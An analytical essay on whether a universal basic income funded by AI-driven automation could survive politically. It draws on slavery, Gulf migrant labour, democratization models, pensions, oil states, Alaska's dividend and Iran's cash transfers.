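In a dispute over a basic income, the public would presumably side with the government, since most voters would be receiving the income. That is a large advantage, although the Californian billionaires' campaign shows that money can erode it.

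### Producers who had no power

The worry that a basic income may not last assumes that people who do most of the work can demand a high price for it, but for much of history they could not.

In 1860 nearly four million enslaved people lived in the American South. They grew most of the cotton that earned more than half of the country's export income, and received only the food and shelter their owners chose to give them. They could not own property or testify against white people in court. They needed a pass to travel, and armed patrols hunted those who ran. The bargaining arithmetic used earlier depends on each side being free to walk away, but an enslaved person who refused to work faced whatever punishment the owner chose.

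Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, made up about nine-tenths of its population and were just as essential. They rose in 1791, built an army, fought off French, British and Spanish forces, and founded an independent state in 1804. They had been no less productive in 1790, but by 1804 they also had organisation and weapons.

The history of serfdom shows how much workers' bargaining power depends on being able to leave. The plague of 1348 and 1349 killed at least a third of England's people and made the surviving farm workers more valuable. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords broke the law to attract workers, who moved to whoever paid more, and serfdom gradually faded. Labour was also scarce in Russia, but landlords there got the state to tie peasants to the land. The law code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering those who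 fled, and the peasants were not paid more even though their work had become more valuable.

The closest modern parallel is in the six Gulf monarchies, where foreigners hold most private-sector jobs, and more than nine in ten in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. If they all stopped working, building sites, shops and hospitals would close within days. Yet many labourers earn only a few hundred dollars a month, while citizens live largely on public jobs and oil-funded benefits.

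Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer, so quitting can mean losing that right. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates allow no trade unions, and Qatar lets only its citizens form them. In May 2013 thousands of workers at the Dubai construction company Arabtec stopped work over pay, and the authorities ordered dozens of them to leave the country. Recruiters in South Asia could easily find replacements. In 2020, as it prepared to host the football World Cup, Qatar let workers change jobs without their employer's consent. By then the workers had organised support, mostly from abroad, and Qatar acted under pressure from foreign unions and the International Labour Organization.

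These groups lacked some or all of four things that owners of AI companies mostly have:

| Group | Legal rights | Organisation | Exit | Control of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people in the US South | None | Suppressed | Illegal | None |
| Migrant workers in the Gulf | Weak | Banned or restricted | Mainly back home | None |
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | Full, except the right to strike | A union | Other jobs | None |
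| Owners of AI companies | Full, with expensive lawyers | The company itself | Easy for money, hard for data centres | None so far |

The counterexample shows that being needed is not enough to give a group power. Producers must also be able to withhold their work, and that depends heavily on the state. But this offers recipients of a basic income only limited comfort. In the South and in the Gulf, the people who lived off others' work were an organised minority that controlled the law and the police. Recipients would be a scattered majority, and they would have that control only for as long as they controlled the government.

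The last column could also change. If a country's police and army came to rely on a few companies' AI, the owners would gain some control over force, which neither the controllers nor the dockers had. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in support of the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a supplier the military cannot do without creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

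### The cost of winning

If the government wins and takes over the machines, the producers' leverage passes to officials, who also command the police.

Public control has advantages. A state cannot relocate as a private owner can, and the machines' earnings can fund the basic income directly, without relying on taxpayers who might leave. Voters can also remove a minister, which they cannot do to a controlling shareholder. If the alternative is a private monopoly that no competitor can challenge, public control at least gives voters a say in how the monopoly operates. Governments have also handed control back. The American state directed much of industry during the Second World War, when Ford's factories built bombers, but afterwards the factories returned to making cars.

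Carvalho argues that AI might not follow the same course, because factories mattered to national security mainly during major wars, whereas AI has obvious military uses in peacetime too. In the extreme and unlikely scenario he explores, advanced AI stays expensive to build, and the largest AI companies become partners of the state and part of its security apparatus, with no peace treaty to end the arrangement.

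Officials can also use economic power against their opponents. In December 2002 managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike meant to force out President Hugo Chávez. Oil production collapsed, but Chávez outlasted them and dismissed about 18,000 employees, close to half the workforce. Millions of Venezuelans later signed petitions for a vote to remove him, and the government circulated the names among its officials. Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the list to household surveys. After the list circulated, the earnings of people on it fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The losses were modest partly because many of the signers worked for someone other than the state. A person whose whole income is a state payment would have no other employer to rely on.

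Lin's findings describe a milder case in a much stronger democracy. The government used its buying power to make an example of a critic, Anthropic, and tried to turn every military contractor against it. Anthropic could afford to sue, and won on most of its claims in one court. A family that lost its basic income after criticising a minister would have the same constitutional rights but probably couldn't afford to sue. The other court deferred to the military, which suggests that judges would give officials more room if those officials called the machines a matter of national security.

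Anthropic refused, among other uses, the mass surveillance of Americans, which a government would want if it meant to control people who depended on it. A private company's ability to refuse offers some protection, but not much, since a company can change its policy and the Pentagon had other vendors. Supporters of public control can fairly ask why unelected executives should decide what the military may lawfully do. The best answer is probably for legislators to write limits that bind the government whoever owns the machines.

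Emergency control of a plant does not have to become ownership. Parliament could keep the plant running for a fixed period, under managers who take no instructions about who gets paid, and then have to vote again to continue. When Britain took control of the Scunthorpe furnaces, the opposition asked for an expiry date, but the law passed without one.

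## Checking what power recipients would keep

Recipients would need some way to make the government or owners who control the machines keep paying. Most adults in rich countries already have one in the vote, which they would not lose along with their jobs. But some economists and political scientists think ordinary people won the vote because elites needed their labour or feared their anger. If so, automation could weaken the vote.

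### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known model of why a rich elite would let poorer people vote. Acemoglu teaches a simple version of it at MIT in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024). In this version, an elite makes all the political decisions and receives a share θ of national income. Everyone else can revolt, and a revolt always succeeds. The rebels then take everything, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ of the economy.

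Everyone outside the elite has 1 − θ of national income without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so a revolt makes them better off when θ is greater than μ. If the threat of revolt is permanent, the elite is tiny and taxes cause no waste, the elite can prevent a revolt by transferring θ − μ of national income every year, which leaves everyone else as well off as a revolt would.

| Elite's share (θ) | Share a revolt destroys (μ) | Everyone else has now | Everyone else has after a revolt | Concession needed |
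|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% of national income |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% | None |

If automation raised the elite's share from 60% to 90% and changed nothing else, recipients could demand four times as much, even though nobody needed their labour, because they would have less to lose and more to gain.

But automation could also change how much a revolt destroys. Rebels who seized a data centre would depend on foreign chips and models just as a government would. If losing those wiped out 95% of output, the rebels would be poorer than before, and the elite could ignore them. However, an owner who flees leaves the robots behind, so rebels might instead take over an automated factory in better condition than one that relied on its managers. Since automation can raise both numbers, the theory does not settle whether recipients would gain or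 lose leverage.

The model leaves out the fact that real revolts often fail. Suppose a failed revolt also destroys half the economy and cuts the rebels' income from 10% to 5%. In the second row, a revolt would then be worth trying only if its chance of success were above about 11%. Automated police and surveillance could push the chance below that without changing either share.

Acemoglu also considers an elite that can pay for repression. In a more unequal society, the elite would lose more under democracy, so it is willing to spend more on repression. Automation could therefore strengthen both recipients' demands and the elite's resistance to them.

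### Why a brief threat wins votes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that when unrest is rare, an elite cannot end it by handing out money, because everyone knows the payments will stop once the unrest ends.

Take the first row of the table, where a revolt would make everyone else better off by 10% of national income every year. Suppose people value next year's income at 95% of this year's, and the elite pays only in years when a revolt is possible. The rarer those years are, the more each payment has to be worth:

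| Chance of a threat in any year | Payment needed in each such year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% of national income |
| 50% | 19% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 10% | 69% |

The elite has only 60% of national income, so in the last row it cannot buy peace with money alone. It also needs to offer something that lasts after the danger has passed, such as the vote, which lets a poor majority tax the rich in peaceful years too.

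This may explain why Britain's workers gained political power in the nineteenth century that Germany's better-organised workers did not. Germany had the continent's largest left-wing party and a strong labour movement, but Otto von Bismarck's government responded with social insurance and kept control of policy. Men could vote, yet parliament could not appoint ministers. Britain's workers threatened the elite only in bursts, such as the Hyde Park riots of 1866. Parliament responded the next year by expanding the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, said that his aim in introducing an earlier reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

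A basic income that a government introduced in a panic over mass unemployment would be a handout in this sense. Several oil monarchies raised benefits in the same way during the Arab uprisings of 2011. The best time for recipients to ask for lasting protection would be while the government was still frightened.

### Whether workers' power brought democracy

Historians can find a riot before almost any reform, so the examples do not prove much. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, ran a more systematic test on 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938. They could not directly measure how frightened elites were, so they counted revolutions in other countries, which would have alarmed rulers and encouraged their opponents.

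One more revolution elsewhere in Europe went with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%. A 4% chance of reform, for example, would become almost 7%. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution, as we would expect if fear was spreading. An unmeasured cause could still explain the pattern, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that it would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the factors they measured, such as income and war.

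They also found that the threat did less to extend the vote where income was more unequal. This is a bad sign for recipients in an automated economy, although reliable inequality figures exist for only some of the countries.

Two other studies examine which groups posed the threat. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), Adaner Usmani measured ordinary people's "disruptive capacity" by the share of workers in industries where strikes do the most damage, such as manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. Countries with a larger share of such workers tended to be more democratic, while those with powerful landlords tended to be less so. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig examined anti-government movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to lead to democracy. The evidence was weaker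 for movements of the urban middle class.

People living on a basic income could not shut down a factory by striking, but they could still hold mass protests, which can succeed without a strike. In August 2024, student-led protests in Bangladesh drove out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, after the army declined to fire on the protesters. This kind of power depends on soldiers who can refuse an order, so recipients should care at least as much about who staffs the police and the army, and whether machines replace them, as about who runs the factories.

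#### Other explanations

Political parties sometimes extended the vote for their own reasons. In Britain in 1867, the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli, who had helped defeat a Liberal reform, passed a more radical one. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was chasing new voters, since most of them lived in towns, where his party was weak, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control its details. Changing values seem to explain votes for women better than fear does, because women's votes had little effect on how much the rich would pay.

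War is a more serious rival explanation. Governments needed millions of men to fight and offered them votes in return. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war added three to four percentage points to the share of men who could vote but had no clear effect on when countries passed major reforms. A third explanation is that industry needed educated workers, so factory owners had less to fear from voters who wanted schools.

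Von Knebel (2026) reviews this research in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization, because countries where many citizens own weapons are not noticeably more democratic. But in Europe the fear came mostly from strikes and crowds, not privately owned guns, so this is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson.

Which of these explanations is right matters little for recipients, because automation threatens the source of power in nearly all of them. Drones could replace conscripts, and software could replace educated workers. The exception is the explanation based on changing values.

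#### Garfinkel's bet against democracy

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, uses the history of democracy to predict how automation would affect politics. For about five thousand years nearly all states were dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the last two centuries. Industry made elites more afraid of unrest and less afraid of voters, partly because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate. Once machines did the work, strikes would be useless, and the police might not need people either. Voters would also demand much more from the rich, because sharing out the income from machines would do less damage than breaking up a working factory. Elites would therefore have less reason to tolerate democracy and more to lose from it. Garfinkel would bet on a large decline in democracy over the next several centuries.

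Von Knebel describes a theory that elites accept democracy more easily when they can move their money abroad, because this limits how much voters can take from them. If the theory is right, an exit tax, which is part of the usual advice on taxing the rich, would protect the revenue for a basic income but give the rich another reason to oppose democracy.

The strongest reply is that starting a democracy and keeping one are different problems. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. An automated economy would be far richer than that. But every rich democracy in their data still needed its workers, so we can't tell from it what would happen to one that didn't. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) also argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that very unequal democracies are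 more vulnerable to coups because the rich have more to gain from one.

### What a vote is worth against money

Voters can also lose influence without losing the vote. In a second model that Acemoglu teaches, a small elite and a large public compete to control policy. Democracy gives the public an advantage, but the elite can spend money to cancel that advantage.

Suppose cancelling the advantage the public gains from voting takes $1 billion, and there are 100 rich owners. Each spends an extra $10 million, and the elite gets its way just as often as it did before anyone else could vote. The public does not match this spending because each person has too little at stake. With fewer owners, each gets a bigger share of the gains, so the elite wins more often. This resembles Harrington's picture of elections that continue but decide little.

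The result assumes that money is as effective in a democracy as elsewhere. If the law makes money less effective, the public wins more often. Britain limits what a party can spend on a general election to about £34 million. In the United States, the Supreme Court has struck down most limits on campaign spending since 1976, so California could not have capped what billionaires spent against the wealth tax.

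Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, found that democracies collect more tax than other governments, but that democracy has a much weaker effect on inequality, if any. One explanation is that the middle class controls elections and directs the benefits to itself. That would change if most people lived on a basic income, because the voter in the middle would be a recipient. If 80% of voters depended on the payment, a larger share than any group of welfare recipients has ever made up, a party that promised to cut it would need to win over many of them.

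Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a cycle that could still undo this advantage. Inequality gives the rich more influence, which weakens democracy and makes it less able to reduce inequality. They warn that sudden job losses could speed up this cycle. That is a reason to limit political spending before the losses happen.

### Pensioners, who cannot strike

Millions of people already live on transfers and keep them, as Trammell and Ho pointed out, and this is still the best evidence against the worry that people without bargaining power would lose a basic income. Nearly 70 million Americans receive Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme. Very few of them could hurt the economy by refusing to work, yet their payments have grown with prices for half a century, under governments that wanted to spend less.

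Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) argues that welfare programmes create their own defenders, because a cut takes something definite from people who will notice, while the savings are spread thinly over everyone else. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both won large victories and wanted a smaller state, but Pierson found that the welfare state mostly survived them. In May 1981 Reagan proposed a sharp cut in pensions for people who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

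Andrea Campbell (2003), in *How Policies Make Citizens*, showed that Social Security helped turn older Americans into a political force. It gave them money, free time and a reason to pay attention to politics, and they wrote letters in large numbers when politicians threatened the program. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with less than half of those under 25. On this evidence, a basic income could lead its recipients to organize to defend it.

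Disabled people are a harder test, since some have never been able to work. In 2025 the British government planned to make it harder to qualify for its main disability payment. More than 120 of its own MPs objected, and ministers dropped the change during the debate, hours before the vote. But they still cut a separate health top-up roughly in half for most new claimants. Existing recipients can complain to their MP about a cut, but future ones don't yet know it will affect them.

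#### How far the comparison holds

A worker who pays into a pension for 40 years feels entitled to it, and most of the people paying for it agree. Franklin Roosevelt relied on this when he funded Social Security from payroll taxes, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The workers who fund today's pensions expect to receive one too, and the government still needs those workers.

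Recipients of a basic income would, after a generation or two, have paid nothing into it, and workers would no longer fund it. But nobody would have to imagine growing old to value the payment, because everyone would already be getting it.

Two American programmes that recipients did not pay into fared much worse than pensions. The main cash benefit for poor families with children, most of them headed by single mothers, lost about half its real value between 1970 and 1996. Most voters had never received it and did not expect to. Congress then replaced it with a benefit that had time limits and work requirements.

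In 2021 Congress expanded the child tax credit and paid part of it monthly, at up to $300 a child, to nearly all families. After six months it let the payments lapse. Partly as a result, child poverty rose from 5.2% to 12.4% in a year, by a measure that counts such benefits. Tens of millions of parents had received the payments, but no movement formed that was strong enough to save them. Six months may have been too short for people to come to rely on the money.

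A programme can also survive while its terms get worse. Supplemental Security Income, which goes to poor Americans who are old or disabled, does not depend on past work. To qualify in 1989, a single person could have no more than $2,000 in savings. The limit was still $2,000 in 2025, although prices had more than doubled. A basic income without automatic increases could lose value in the same way, without anyone voting for a cut.

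Pensioners are therefore a counterexample to the claim that people who cannot strike will always lose their income, but a payment without contributions might be less safe than a pension. The most useful lessons for a legislator are to include everyone, link the payment to prices or output, and let it run long enough for people to plan their lives around it.

### How cash changes political behaviour

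Supporters hope that a basic income would give people the time and security to take part in politics, while critics such as Harrington expect it to make them passive. A large American experiment found little sign of either effect.

From late 2020, the non-profit OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Another 2,000, chosen at random from the same pool, received $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues compared the two groups in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024) and found that the extra money had little or no effect on whether people took part in politics, which party they supported or what policies they wanted.

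This is good evidence that $1,000 a month does not by itself make people stop voting. It is weaker evidence about a society where most people depend on the payment. The participants knew that their payments would end after three years. No politician was threatening to take the money away, whereas Campbell's pensioners became most active when their income was in danger.

The payment would also need support from people who might prefer a job. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to imagine that machines could do many of the jobs people do now:

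| Policy | Support |
|---|---|
| Limit machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs | 85% |
| Guarantee everyone an income that covers basic needs | 60% |
| Pay people to do useful tasks, even if machines could do them faster or cheaper | 58% |

Respondents favoured keeping machines out of most jobs far more than replacing the lost wages, and they supported a guaranteed income and paid public work almost equally. When Pew asked in 2020 about paying every adult $1,000 a month, without mentioning machines, 45% were in favour and 54% against. Both polls predate the current wave of AI, so opinion may have shifted. They suggest that a politician who wanted to end a basic income could offer an attractive replacement, such as guaranteed jobs. Those jobs might be worthwhile, but they would bring back a duty to work.

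### Whether a basic income strengthens workers

While many people still have jobs, a basic income might help them organise. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright compared it to a strike fund that never runs out. When the United Auto Workers struck in 2023, the union paid each striker $500 a week. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cover nearly half of that at no cost to the union. It would also let a worker refuse a bad job, as the café cook could.

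In *The Basic Income Illusion*, the political theorists Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk (2018) argue that a generous basic income would be a result of workers' power and could not replace it. In their view, a small payment would not let people refuse work, because they could not live on it. A large one would require heavy taxes on the rich, who would resist, partly by withholding investment. Only a well-organised working class could overcome that resistance, but people have turned to basic income because workers are no longer well organised.

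The figures support the claim that the fight for a basic income would be hard. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $16,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for a single person, would cost $5.4 trillion, or 18% of national output. That is about as much as all federal taxes raise now. Only about a tenth of American workers belong to unions, half the share in the early 1980s.

The experiment supports them on small payments too. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the control group and did not end up in noticeably better jobs. But only a few people in any one town received the money, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. If every worker could afford to hold out a little longer, wages and conditions might improve.

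Their argument is weaker against a payment that starts small and grows. Many pension schemes began with modest benefits for a limited group and expanded as more voters relied on them. A government could also introduce a basic income during a crisis even if unions were weak, as governments did with emergency payments in the pandemic, but keeping it afterwards would be harder.

Automation limits how long workers can bargain, because a strike works only while somebody needs their labour. The American dockworkers used their leverage in 2024 to raise their own pay and delay automation. They could have demanded something for everyone, such as a public share in the ports' profits, but a union has little reason to do this, since its members would bear the cost of the strike while everyone shared the gains. Bell and Korinek recommend strengthening unions, especially in the office jobs that AI is likely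 to disrupt. If recipients will one day need legal protections that last after their labour is no longer needed, these office workers may be the last with enough power to win them.

### Whether owners would pay to keep their customers

Producers as a group would not gain by funding their own customers (see the opening section), but some might gain at the expense of others. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) built a model in which owners hold all the political power and asked when they would choose a basic income.

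In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, from basic food to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner with the best technology. AI replaces the skilled workers, so the middle class disappears and everyone who works earns the same low wage.

Suppose that wage buys ten goods, each priced at $1 and costing the owner 40 cents to make. The owners of the first ten goods earn 60 cents per customer, and the owner of the fifteenth good sells nothing. Now let the government tax profits and share out the money. A tax of about 56% raises $5 per person, which is enough for everyone to buy 15 goods:

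| | No basic income | Basic income of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods each person buys | 10 | 15 |
| Owner of good 5 earns, per customer | $0.60 | $0.27 |
| Owner of good 15 earns, per customer | Nothing | $0.27 |
| All owners together earn, per customer | $6 | $4 |

There will be a basic income of $5 if the owner of good 15 sets policy, and none if the owner of good 5 does. Which rich people have power therefore matters as much as how much power the rich have.

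Saint-Paul then lets the owners compete to pay politicians. The owners of the first ten goods, the necessities, would lose $3.33 per customer from the basic income, while the owners of the next five, the luxuries, would gain only $1.33. The makers of necessities can therefore outbid the makers of luxuries, and redistribution falls to zero. The basic income raises sales by $5, but making the extra goods costs $2, so the owners as a group are always $2 worse off.

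This is a useful correction to the claim that companies will protect a basic income because they need customers. A luxury carmaker might lobby for one, but a supermarket owner would have little reason to, since people buy food first. The model's exact result depends on strong assumptions. One is that no rival undercuts an owner, so prices never fall and all of AI's savings go to profit. With competition, the same wage would buy more goods, and owners would have less to spend on lobbying. Another is that the tax falls only on profits from selling to ordinary people. If wages fell to zero, there would be no sales and nothing to tax, so the model cannot describe a fully automated economy in which owners sell mainly to one another.

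The assumption that workers have no political power is the most important one for recipients, because their votes are the main thing that could prevent the result. Saint-Paul also considers what happens if popular pressure makes some redistribution unavoidable. If the makers of necessities expect redistribution to cost them enough, they prefer to block AI and keep paying their skilled workers. In that case, recipients' power would lead owners not to automate some jobs, before any basic income existed.

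## Comparing with governments that already live on a few sources of income

No government yet lives on taxes from a few AI companies, but several have lived on oil for decades. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because their income comes mainly from a resource rather than from taxing their citizens. They are the closest real examples of how governments treat people whose work they do not need.

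Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the theory to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Oil money came from foreigners, and pumping the oil had little to do with the rest of the economy, so the government could grow without taxing its citizens. This made it more independent of them and gave it money to bribe or coerce opponents. Later writers reduced the argument to a slogan, "no representation without taxation".

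### Generosity or neglect

The theory has produced two opposite predictions about how ordinary people will fare. One is that rulers will buy peace with schools, hospitals and public jobs. The other is that they will keep the money, because a ruler who lives on oil gains little tax from a healthier, better educated population and may fear that educated people will organise against him.

Both have happened. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa. The two countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then kept one autocrat for decades.

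| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | About $8,000 a year | About $8,000 a year |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

The comparison slightly favors Oman, because it began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. Even so, after some 15 years of oil wealth controlled by the president's small circle, Equatorial Guinea still had higher child mortality than the rest of sub-Saharan Africa.

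Eibl and Hertog think an oil ruler who feels safe will usually enrich himself and his allies. He becomes generous when a mass movement threatens to overthrow him and he believes public spending will win over its supporters. Oil revenue lets him pay for both soldiers and schools without raising taxes. He also prefers providing hospitals to holding elections because it leaves him in control.

This idea comes from Oman's history. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the 1960s, hated debt and stalled most plans for schools and clinics. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he gave 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. By then Marxist rebels in the southern region of Dhofar wanted to liberate the whole country, and a second group soon began organising in the north. In July 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew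 him with British support. Qaboos and the British both thought development would prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Military spending also kept growing, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rebels.

To see whether the pattern was general, Eibl and Hertog looked at oil-rich countries where a mass movement had tried to take over the central government. They compared each with a weighted mix of oil-rich countries that had followed a similar path beforehand but had no such movement. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the countries with these movements, and access to health care and education became more equal. Separatist movements did not consistently bring these benefits, and neither did revolts in countries without much oil.

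Eibl and Hertog's result seems to depend on left-wing movements, which demand redistribution. They found no similar effect for religious or far-right movements, though there were few of those. Repression also increased after every kind of revolt. The study measured schooling and health, so it supports a link between fear and public services more directly than one between fear and cash.

This finding qualifies the argument that brief threats won ordinary people the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite offers votes because it cannot afford to buy peace with occasional payments. Oil rulers could, and the owners of highly productive machines might be able to as well. Frightened owners might then agree to a basic income to avoid sharing power.

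Drago and Laine argue that people should not rely on threats of revolt, because a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed, and because AI surveillance and drones would let states spot and defeat nearly any uprising. Oman is evidence against their first point, because its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s and the government still provides generous services. But Omanis did protest in 2011, and Qaboos responded by promising 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment for job seekers. The point about drones is harder to answer with oil states, since Oman's Dhofar rebels held out in the mountains for a decade, which would be much harder today.

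### Whether oil harms democracy

Recipients' votes are their main protection, so it matters whether relying on oil income weakens democracy. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East and after Ross accounted for differences such as income. He found tentative support for several explanations, including that low taxes reduce demands for a say in government and that governments use oil money to pay for repression.

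Comparing countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia has a great deal of oil and no elected parliament, but it was already an absolute monarchy when drillers struck oil in 1938. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such tendency, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy slightly.

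Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this long history hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but governments seized control of the industry just as prices soared. After that, Andersen and Ross found, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012) estimates that oil states are 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

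If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a political problem when states began to collect the money themselves. That is most relevant to a future in which governments own the machines or take most of the income from them, and less relevant to one in which private owners threaten to leave.

According to Drago and Laine, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

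Reviews of the research still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Anar Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy across the world. Smith and Waldner argue that the harm is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may not be real. Some of these tiny states might not exist without oil, so there are no similar states without it to compare them with. They also find that since the 1980s oil may have helped new democracies survive in some regions. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers.

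The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Venezuela is the most worrying exception, because Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled a democracy that oil had arguably financed for decades. None of these studies includes a democracy that could do without most of its citizens' work, so they cannot rule out the danger that Garfinkel describes.

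### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an equal share of its oil wealth once a year since 1982. The payment has no means test or work requirement, but it has never been enough to live on.

In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's income from oil and mineral leases and royalties into a fund, and to protect the money in it from being spent. A later law set out how to share the fund's earnings. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the formula:

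1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five years and take 21% of it, which is roughly one average year's income.
2. Move half of that into a separate account for dividends.
3. Divide the account by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund earned $3 billion a year for five years, the first step would give $3.15 billion and the second $1.575 billion. Shared among 630,000 people, the $1.575 billion would come to $2,500 each.

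For more than 30 years lawmakers followed the formula. Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Lawmakers could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but did not hold a vote. Each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

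One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the money to flow automatically. In 2017 the court ruled against them. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature has to approve any spending of its earnings each year, and the governor can veto that spending. Neither the formula in law nor the separate account in the treasury obliged the state to pay Alaskans.

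The formula is still in the statute, but lawmakers no longer follow it. In 2024 they set the main dividend at a quarter of their annual draw from the fund (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*, 2024). The payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023 (Juneau Empire, *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*). The $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest dividend since 1982 after inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

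Alaska's dividend formula would have paid each recipient about $3,800 in 2026. Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget* reports that this would have drained hundreds of millions of dollars from the state's main savings account, and that the House voted 21 to 19 for a smaller payment. Paying the full dividend to more than 600,000 people would have cost at least $2.3 billion, compared with about $8 billion of state money in the operating budget.

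Alaska has no income tax or state sales tax, and more than 60% of its general budget now comes from its Permanent Fund, according to the Juneau Independent. Money paid out as dividends therefore can't be spent on schools, police and health care. In KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), one senator described schools that were "falling apart, literally falling apart" and asked whether people wanted schools or large cheques.

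A smaller dividend is an unusual way to pay for schools. In 2026 everyone received $2,600 less than the formula would have given them, so a family of four lost $10,400 whether it was rich or poor. An income tax that raised the same amount would have taken much less from poor families and much more from rich ones.

Oil companies affected how much money there was to share, though they did not force this choice by threatening to shut down. In 2013 the legislature cut oil taxes to encourage investment, and voters narrowly kept the cut the next year. In 2020 voters rejected a higher tax on the largest oil fields after a campaign in which the industry far outspent its opponents. The dividend's supporters also have some power. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*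 (2025).

### Iran's cash transfers

Iran's payment was far more generous than Alaska's and lost its value much faster. Until 2010 the government kept fuel cheap, with petrol at about 10 US cents a litre. Karshenas and Tabatabai (2019), in *Universal Basic Income by Default*, report that price subsidies cost more than $100 billion a year and that 70% of the money went to 30% of the population. In December 2010 the government raised the prices sharply and in return entitled each Iranian to 455,000 rials a month in cash, then worth $45. An average household received two-thirds of the minimum wage. The government paid each household's total to its head, so the scheme was not quite a basic income.

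In 2008 officials asked families to declare their income and assets, then sorted the families into three groups, planning to pay nothing to the richest group. So many people objected to the group they were put in that the government gave up and paid everyone the same.

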